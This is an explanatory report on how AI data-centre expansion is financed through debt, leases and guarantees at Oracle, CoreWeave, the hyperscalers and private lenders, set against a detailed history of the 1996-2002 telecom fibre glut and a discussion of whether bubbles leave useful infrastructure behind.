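On 28 October Oracle told investors that its free cash flow would turn positive in the first half of 2028 and exceed $30 billion in the year to May 2029. It also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of financing before its 2030 financial year, and its shares rose as much as 13% that day. Five days later it announced plans to raise $20 billion from shares and bonds, which would reach that limit. S&P forecasts a deficit twice that size for the current year alone, so the promise is credible only if Oracle had already raised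 much of the money, or if someone else buys the chips.

董 reports in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！* that Oracle has been discussing that second option with Goldman Sachs and Apollo, a large private investment firm. A separate company funded by outside investors would buy the chips and lease them to Oracle. Oracle would borrow less but owe rent, so investors who watch only the $20 billion limit could miss a large new obligation.

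In October, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for five years cost lenders a record $261,000 a year. That price implies a more than 20% chance that Oracle defaults within the five years. This probably overstates the risk, because the same method gives a figure of over 7% for Nvidia, the world's most valuable company.

#### CoreWeave and other neoclouds

CoreWeave had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, nearly all of it costs about 7%, because most of the customers whose contracts back it have excellent credit. Investors now want 15% to 16% on its bonds that aren't backed by customer contracts.

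A hypothetical example shows why losses can fall so unevenly. A neocloud's site costs $10 billion. Shareholders provide $2 billion, unsecured bondholders provide $1 billion, and lenders with first claim on the contracts and equipment provide $7 billion. If the site turns out to be worth $6.5 billion, those lenders take all of it and lose $0.5 billion. The shareholders and bondholders lose their entire investment.

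CoreWeave also takes the opposite position to Meta on leases. It rents buildings for 15 years or more and sells the capacity for shorter periods, as Parekh notes in a summary of reports by the *New York Times* and *Financial Times*. If its customers leave, it still owes the rent, and its landlords could lose a tenant during a glut if it can't pay.

Newer builders are further from earning income they can borrow against. SB Energy, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank controls, has not finished a data centre but needs $174 billion to deliver on $430 billion of contracts, mostly with OpenAI. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps a fifth of the roughly $250 billion it needs. If these companies run out of money, much of that spending will never happen. The losses would fall on investors who had already put money in, and on customers such as OpenAI that were counting on the capacity.

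#### Private credit funds and insurers

Blue Owl, Apollo, Blackstone and BlackRock mostly invest other people's money. Banks arrange many of the loans and then sell them to insurers and other investors, so a loss could reach people who don't know they are exposed to companies like CoreWeave. In a chip deal for Anthropic, Blackstone was leading an $18 billion layer of debt and putting in $9 billion itself. That layer gets repaid only after a safer $42 billion layer. Chips lose value faster than buildings, so these lenders depend much more on the customer's ability to pay than lenders against buildings do.

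Holding many different deals protects investors less than it seems to. Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price, argues that the risks all come from a small group of companies and the same wave of AI spending, even when the borrowers and types of loan differ. An insurer could own bonds from a data centre campus, a chip fund and a neocloud that all depend on the same AI lab.

### Lenders became choosier in autumn 2026

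By September, worldwide AI borrowing was about 80% below its June level. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that his bank was tightening its lending, and about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus fell to distressed prices. 金融界 reported in late October that bankers were finding it harder to pass the risk on to insurers and other buyers, and a large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to its limit on lending to the technology sector.

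CoreWeave's shares dropped about 15.5% on 14 October, while yields on its bonds rose above 15%, according to Phillips and Peck (2026) in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*. The bonds had yielded 9.675% when CoreWeave sold them in June. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new kind of company and act irrationally. An index of chip makers' shares fell that day for the sixth session in a row, leaving it down 7.5% for the month.

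AI wasn't the only cause. Phillips and Peck point out that American inflation figures that morning were higher than expected and briefly pushed the government's ten-year borrowing cost above 5.3%, which tends to hurt all corporate bonds. AI borrowing may be part of the reason government yields are high. It accounted for 49% of new bonds from financially solid companies in 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited in IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026). A Goldman Sachs strategist warned that AI companies willing to pay almost any rate could crowd out other borrowers. Households, small firms and governments would then pay more for loans whether or not the data centres succeeded.

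Money was still available at a price. In about one week of October, SpaceX, Oracle and the chip company Broadcom were arranging more than $150 billion of debt, including the Anthropic deal. Analysts at Bank of America said there was still ample capital for strong companies and for projects that suppliers guarantee. But OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. Meta's directors wanted to raise money before "even more companies have absorbed available capital", according to a company filing. Raising money early is like ordering chips early, and if every company does it, money will become even scarcer.

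### Warnings about debt and hidden promises

The official warnings are more about how companies are paying for AI than about whether it works. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Moody's warned in July of a threat to credit quality at the four hyperscalers, Oracle and CoreWeave. These businesses used to need few physical assets but now need enormous amounts of equipment and borrowed money. Moody's put their direct debt at about $460 billion. It also stressed that the four hyperscalers' finances were very strong, so for them the warning is about where their credit quality is heading.

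The Bank for International Settlements is more concerned about borrowing that outsiders can't see. Much of the debt sits in separate companies that borrow privately and rely on long leases and purchase commitments, so it doesn't look like ordinary corporate debt. The bank's economists expect a bust to bring fire sales, which would also lower the value of every other lender's collateral.

Guarantees could pass losses back to the strongest companies. The trading firm Citadel Securities told clients in October that even the technology giants could face losses because they support so many projects with their own finances, though it wasn't predicting a credit crunch. The rating agency KBRA found that six of the seven large AI spenders it follows still had low debt relative to their earnings, but that their commitments were growing quickly and would leave them less flexibility later.

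### Surviving a loss is not the same as earning a return

If both of Meta's campuses turned out to be worthless, it might have to pay the full guarantees, about $41 billion. Meta held $90.3 billion of cash and securities in June, according to Longport, so it would have more than half left, but its shareholders would still bear the loss. Mark Zuckerberg says that Meta isn't at risk of going out of business. He is probably right, but investors can't infer from this whether its data centres will earn back their cost.

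A weaker company can also fail with a project that would have paid off for a stronger one. The $50,000 accelerator in the earlier example is rented for 70% of the hours in a year. To pay for itself over five years, it has to earn $1.99 an hour after running costs if its owner borrows at 7%, and $2.43 if its owner borrows at 15%. At $2.20 an hour, it makes money for the first owner and loses money for the second. If the second owner went bankrupt, someone else could buy the chip cheaply and make a profit on it.

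Bond prices are therefore an unreliable guide to whether the industry is overbuilding. Investors in the Louisiana bonds could be paid in full and on time even if the campus stood empty, as long as Meta honoured its guarantee, so a low yield on those bonds mostly reflects confidence in Meta. CoreWeave's plain bonds depend much more directly on future demand for AI computing. But their 15% yield also reflects the company's heavy debts and its need to keep borrowing, and it could stay high even if all its data centres were full.

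## What the telecom overbuild of 1996 to 2002 does and does not show

Sceptics who expect a glut of AI data centres often compare the AI boom with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. American companies borrowed heavily to lay long-distance fibre, found customers for only a small part of its capacity and mostly went bankrupt. The two booms are alike in several ways, including fast efficiency gains and rivals who all build at once. But the telecom companies overestimated demand by far more than today's sceptics think the hyperscalers have.

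### The boom

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local and long-distance phone service to more competition just as the public was discovering the web. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000, and argues that the changes in regulation and technology are essential to understanding both. In a 2002 statement to the Senate, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, Michael Powell, then head of the Federal Communications Commission, recalled a "near hysterical belief" that growth had no limit.

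New long-haul carriers such as Level 3, Qwest, Williams and Global Crossing built national and undersea networks. Scott Cleland (2002), in *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy*, told Congress that telecom companies had borrowed more than $1.5 trillion from banks and issued over $600 billion of bonds since 1996. Only a small part of this money went on building networks, because companies also bought each other and mobile phone licences. Andrew Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, estimated real investment in the American telecom bubble at $150 billion, or 1.5% of GDP, of which about $100 billion went on long-haul fibre. The four hyperscalers' 2026 budgets alone exceed 2% of American GDP, though they spend some of that abroad.

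The number of long-distance fibre miles in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Figures in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) imply a total of about 24 million by then. Zayo and Lumen together now plan to add more than twice that total.

### The bust

In June 2001 Deseret News reported that only 5% of installed fibre was active. A year later the research firm TeleGeography put the share in use at 2.7%, according to Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. These figures exaggerate the waste, because owners always install spare strands. A fairer measure is how much of the equipped capacity was carrying traffic. One analyst, quoted by Laser Focus World in early 2003, estimated this at 5% to 15% for the internet backbone.

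Some people in the industry denied that there was a glut. The consulting firm TeleChoice studied 22 major routes with the carriers' help and found 63% of them "at or near capacity", which meant about 70% full, eWeek reported. TeleChoice expected customers to use up most of the available bandwidth within three years. Fibre makers said supply and demand were much closer if one counted only lit fibre, according to Light Reading. Carriers added equipment as customers arrived, so a lit line could be nearly full while the strands beside it were dark. But any owner who wanted more business could light another strand fairly cheaply, so the dark fibre still pushed prices down.

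The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 phone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million by mid-2001. Estimates of the general fall in prices over two years range from 70% in Light Reading to 88% in Dreazen's article (65% in each year). Over four years, prices on long-distance routes fell by more than 90%, according to Wired (2004), even though internet traffic was still doubling every year. Powell told the Senate that carriers had learned painfully that more traffic did not always bring more revenue. Many of their customers were internet start-ups that had gone bankrupt too.

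When Powell spoke in July 2002, the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value in two years and owed nearly $1 trillion. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), the printed record of the hearing, puts job losses at 317,777 in 2001 and another 165,840 in the first half of 2002. Global Crossing was already bankrupt, and WorldCom, the second-largest long-distance company, had filed for bankruptcy in July.

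Lenders as well as shareholders lost money. Telecom companies accounted for 41% of the value of the bonds that defaulted worldwide in 2001, according to Standard & Poor's figures in Treasury & Risk (2001). Across all industries, 76% of the bonds that defaulted that year had been issued between 1997 and 1999. Altman and Bana calculate in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds* that issuers defaulted on a record $96.9 billion of American high-yield bonds in 2002, or 12.8% of the market. WorldCom's default on more than $23 billion of bonds was the largest up to then, Investment Executive reported. Holders of defaulted bonds recovered an average of 25 cents on the dollar in 2002, but holders of defaulted telecom bonds recovered only 16 cents.

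The companies that sold the equipment did worse than the companies that sold phone service. Investment collapsed, but total revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash, as Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash*. Lucent, an equipment maker, fell in value from $230 billion at the start of 2000 to $16 billion in March 2002, according to Cleland. If AI followed the same path, spending on AI services could keep growing while chipmakers and fibre makers lost most of their orders.

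### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Executives, journalists and the Commerce Department repeated the most damaging mistake, the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months. Dreazen traces the claim to UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. In late 2000 the head of Level 3 cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand.

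Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T, showed with simple arithmetic that internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months. *Internet growth* notes that this rate multiplies traffic by 16 in a year and by nearly 17 million in six years. The American internet backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. After six years of such growth, it would have carried enough traffic to send 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, to each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could handle at best 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

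Traffic did grow that fast in 1995 and 1996, when the web reached the public, but after that it roughly doubled each year. Odlyzko (2010) explained in *off-topic*, an email to network engineers, that when UUNet's executives quoted the higher figure, they were usually talking about the capacity of their own network. Investors therefore took one company's building programme as evidence of customer demand, and used it to justify more building.

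Builders also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network, although the internet made up only a tenth of it. The table projects Odlyzko's estimates of bandwidth at the end of 1997 forward four years.

| Type of traffic | Size at end of 1997 | Yearly growth | Size at end of 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
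| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | – | 399 |

Demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's own figure. If the internet had doubled every 100 days, it alone would have reached about 250,000 on this scale, and total demand would have grown 2,500-fold. Anyone who believed the claim would have thought even a 500-fold increase in capacity was too little.

Odlyzko also tested the idea that users will fill whatever capacity they get, using data from the link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States. The link's capacity grew by 165% a year from 1996 to early 2001, while its traffic grew by 88% a year. When the operators tripled the capacity of the congested link in late 1998, traffic growth sped up briefly and then returned to its usual pace. This is worrying for AI companies that expect cheaper computing to create its own demand. But university users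 probably paid nothing extra for using the link more, so the example is a poor guide to how paying customers respond to lower prices.

### Many companies on the same routes

A correct demand forecast did not save a company if its rivals also built. Odlyzko, who later advised on lawsuits over the crash, writes in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an engineers' discussion, that Global Crossing's plan correctly assumed demand would double each year. The company also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits, but they got them, and its transatlantic business soon had many competitors. Its expansion into land networks added to its losses.

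The same thing happened on land. Charles Gerena, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes companies in Washington, D.C., laying fibre next to lines that others had buried the month before, until the mayor halted the digging. An executive at TeleChoice thought the 800 strands between Denver and Chicago were about right for long-term needs, but said eight companies had probably built them when two would have been enough (Rocky Mountain News' *Fiber-optic fallout*). If each dug its own trench, six were unnecessary. At the $53,000 a kilometre that Epoch AI assumes for installation today, six 1,000-mile routes would cost about $510 million.

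This is the duplication that Mankiw and Whinston's model predicts when companies sell nearly identical products. The extra carriers did little harm while prices were high, but once they fell, eight owners had to compete for customers whose traffic could have fitted on one or two networks. AI companies also build similar sites, but a data centre can serve customers almost anywhere with a good connection, while a cable is useful only to those sending data along its path. The owner of an AI data centre can therefore seek tenants more widely, but also competes with more owners.

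### Equipment that multiplied each strand's capacity

New fibre accounted for the smaller part of the increase in capacity. The larger part came from dense wavelength-division multiplexing, a technique that sends many colours of light down one strand, each carrying a separate signal. Odlyzko estimates that this raised the capacity of a strand about 100-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Fibre miles grew fivefold, so potential capacity grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold.

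Carriers spent billions of dollars on digging just as better equipment was removing the need for it. Even without new fibre, that equipment could in principle have met the extra demand 25 times over, though some older strands couldn't use the newest kind. By late 2002, traffic on the entire American internet backbone averaged about 300 gigabits a second, less than half of what one strand with 80 colours of light could carry.

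### Vendor loans and capacity swaps

Equipment makers, including Lucent, lent carriers money to buy their products. A maker could report the sale at once but got its money back only if the carrier survived. The loans let carriers with few customers keep building and made the equipment business look healthier than it was.

Carriers also swapped capacity. If two carriers each sell the other $100 million of capacity on different routes, hardly any cash changes hands, but each reports $100 million of revenue and spreads the cost of what it bought over 20 years. Each can therefore show a $95 million profit that year without gaining a new customer. Cleland listed swaps among the "tricks of the trade" that managers used to lift their share prices. WorldCom went much further, with accounting irregularities of more than $7.4 billion. Odlyzko thinks creative accounting delayed the industry's financial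 collapse by about a year.

The closest parallel today is the investment that cloud companies make in the AI labs that buy their computing. Anthropic's revenue from customers has covered nearly all of its cloud bills so far, unlike that of many telecom start-ups. The labs that depend on new investment to pay for computing are more like those start-ups.

### What became of the networks

Bankruptcy left the fibre in place and intensified price competition. Carriers such as Global Crossing and 360networks came out of bankruptcy with much less debt, and could then undercut rivals that still had to repay theirs. TeleGeography's research director told Wired that the glut would end only if someone sent out a fleet of backhoes to tear up the fibre.

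Users gained from the low prices. By 2004 many households could buy a broadband connection for only a few dollars more than dial-up, partly because internet providers paid so little for long-distance capacity. But cheap long-distance fibre was of limited use until other companies had invested in the connections to homes and offices, which were still slow or expensive. Only about 14 million American households had broadband in mid-2002.

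It is less clear that later users filled the fibre from the boom. From talking to people in the industry, Odlyzko has the impression that much of it was never lit because better fibre came on the market. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and put cable in only one, and could later blow the new fibre through the empty ones. Another engineer in the same discussion replied that most of the old fibre should still work, and Odlyzko asked for better data. If Odlyzko is right, the most useful legacy of the boom was its trenches and pipes.

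Many of these networks now belong to Lumen, which signed the AI fibre contracts described earlier. IEEE ComSoc's *Lumen to acquire Alkira to accelerate its push into multi-cloud* recounts that Lumen's predecessor, CenturyLink, bought Qwest in 2011 and Level 3 in 2017. Level 3 had already absorbed Global Crossing. Many of the conduits that now let Lumen add cable quickly came from Qwest.

None of this rescued the original investors. Level 3's market value fell from $28 billion at the start of 2000 to $1 billion in March 2002. CenturyLink later paid $25 billion for the company, but by then Level 3 had raised more money and bought other networks. The long wait also raised the amount investors needed to get back. An investor who spent $100 on a route in 2000 and wanted a 10% yearly return would have needed nearly $1,100 from it by 2025.

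### How far the comparison holds

| | Telecom, around 2001 | AI data centres, late 2026 | Effect on the analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unused share at completion | About 97% of fibre, and 85% to 95% of equipped backbone capacity | Nearly all powered capacity has a tenant, though some chips wait for power | Weakens it, for now |
| Asset life | Decades for glass and conduits | About six years at most for two-thirds of the cost | Weakens it: a glut would end sooner but leave less behind |
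| Funding | Heavy debt at new companies with little income | Mostly cash from profitable companies, with debt paying for about a third | Weakens it for the four hyperscalers, supports it for neoclouds |
| Customers | Other carriers and internet start-ups, many of which failed | Large companies, and a few AI labs with very large contracts | Partly supports it |
| Pace of efficiency gains | Capacity per strand up about threefold a year | Power needed for a given model falling perhaps two- to eightfold a year | Supports it |
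| Demand against forecast | Fourfold growth in four years, where the popular claim implied 2,500-fold | Growth at or a little above what the building plans require | Weakens it strongly |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. In 1997 UUNet's chief scientist said "the capacity crunch is real", and carriers were rushing to meet orders from internet providers. The shortage ended when the new networks opened. The AI data centres that sceptics worry about will mostly open in 2028 and 2029, so full data centres in late 2026 are only about as reassuring as busy networks were in 1998.

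The last row matters most. Telecom builders who believed the popular claim expected internet traffic to grow more than tenfold a year, but it only doubled each year. Satoshi Matsuoka's central case depends on AI use growing about 1.9-fold a year, and he thinks it is growing two- to threefold. Even in his slower case, with 45% of capacity in use by 2029, many owners would lose money, but the surplus would be far smaller than the telecom one.

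Today's measurements are also better in one respect, because cloud companies and Anthropic publish revenue, which customers have paid, whereas the telecom industry relied on a traffic figure that nobody could check. Odlyzko and a colleague published better estimates in 1998, but few investors noticed. Spending is a better guide than token counts, which are less reliable for the reasons Matsuoka gives. MacCarthy cites an estimate of about 439 trillion tokens a day worldwide, and reports that consumers' spending on AI has reached $40 billion this year, more than three times the figure a year ago.

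The efficiency row is the sceptics' best argument. Telecom traffic kept doubling each year whether capacity was scarce or plentiful, so a 100-fold improvement in equipment turned almost entirely into surplus. AI spending has risen while prices fell, but only during a shortage. If AI use grows at its own pace, as internet traffic did, better software and chips could create a surplus even if no one built another data centre.

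How the data centres are funded affects who would bear the losses. Microsoft or Alphabet could write off a year of bad investment and carry on, so a glut would be less likely to end in a wave of defaults like the one that hit telecom bonds. The effect on neoclouds and developers would probably be closer to the telecom crash.

### Whether a bubble can be useful

Some writers argue that society can gain from a bubble even though its investors lose money. The economic historian Carlota Perez divides technological revolutions into an installation phase, when excited investors pay for new infrastructure, and a deployment phase, when the rest of the economy learns to use it. Wang and Chen note that this pattern fits several earlier technologies, and that productivity gains often arrive late because businesses have to reorganise around the new machines.

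Sober investors might build too little because the owner of a railway or a cable can't charge users for everything they gain from it, so some projects that would benefit society never look profitable. Investors who overestimate their returns will fund those projects. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who have written a book defending certain bubbles, add that excitement also solves a coordination problem. A power company won't build a plant for data centres that may never open, while nobody will build the data centres without power. If everyone believes in the same future, they invest at the same time. Ben Thompson, who writes a technology business newsletter, applies the argument to AI and expects power supplies and chip factories to outlast the chips in the data centres.

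Investors who buy during a boom don't always lose as a group. Wang and Chen cite research showing that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but doesn't necessarily lead to lower average returns.

Odlyzko judges that the $100 billion spent on long-haul fibre during the telecom boom was a waste, apart from some indirect benefits, although the boom is the usual example of a useful bubble. He thinks the internet start-ups of the same years were worthwhile, because they cost only $10 billion to $20 billion and Yahoo alone was worth more to society than all the failures cost. Better equipment would have made long-haul bandwidth much cheaper even without the extra digging, so the bubble was only partly responsible for low prices. Much of what users saved was money that investors lost, and society gained only from the new things people did because bandwidth was cheap.

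British railways are a better example. Investors put about £200 million into them in the mania of the 1840s, roughly 40% of a year's GDP. Share prices implied that the railways would earn £30 million to £50 million in 1850, compared with only £6.2 million in the year to June 1845. Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of their money, but that society lost much less, because the lines carried passengers and goods for decades. An earlier, smaller mania in the 1830s looked like a success within a few years. Unlike data centres, the railways didn't need two-thirds of their value replaced every six years to keep running.

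AI data centres would do worse on this test than railways, because nearly two-thirds of the four hyperscalers' 2026 spending will probably go on equipment that will be worth little by the early 2030s. The rest, about $255 billion for buildings, power and cooling, is more than twice what telecom companies spent on long-haul fibre during the whole boom, without adjusting for inflation. But these assets are useful only to someone who can afford to fill the buildings with computers. A newcomer who got Bernstein's gigawatt campus free, without its computers, would have to spend $26.8 billion on new ones, saving only about a third of the full cost. By contrast, a company that bought a bankrupt fibre network got nearly everything except the equipment at the ends.

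Power infrastructure would be the most useful thing left. A new power plant or transmission line can serve homes and factories if the data centre it was meant for closes, and electricity would probably become cheaper for everyone on that grid. Data centres may also need the power later. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030. However, some of this equipment would have existed anyway, because turbines are so scarce that a data centre developer who buys one may be taking it from a utility that would have used it to supply other customers.

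The chips could still do some good in a bust. Their owners would rent them out for little more than the cost of electricity, so universities or small companies could afford work that is now too expensive for them. Anything they learned would outlast the chips, as would the better training methods the labs have developed. But they would have only a few years to find uses for the cheap computing, whereas people had more than a decade to find uses for cheap fibre after the telecom bust.
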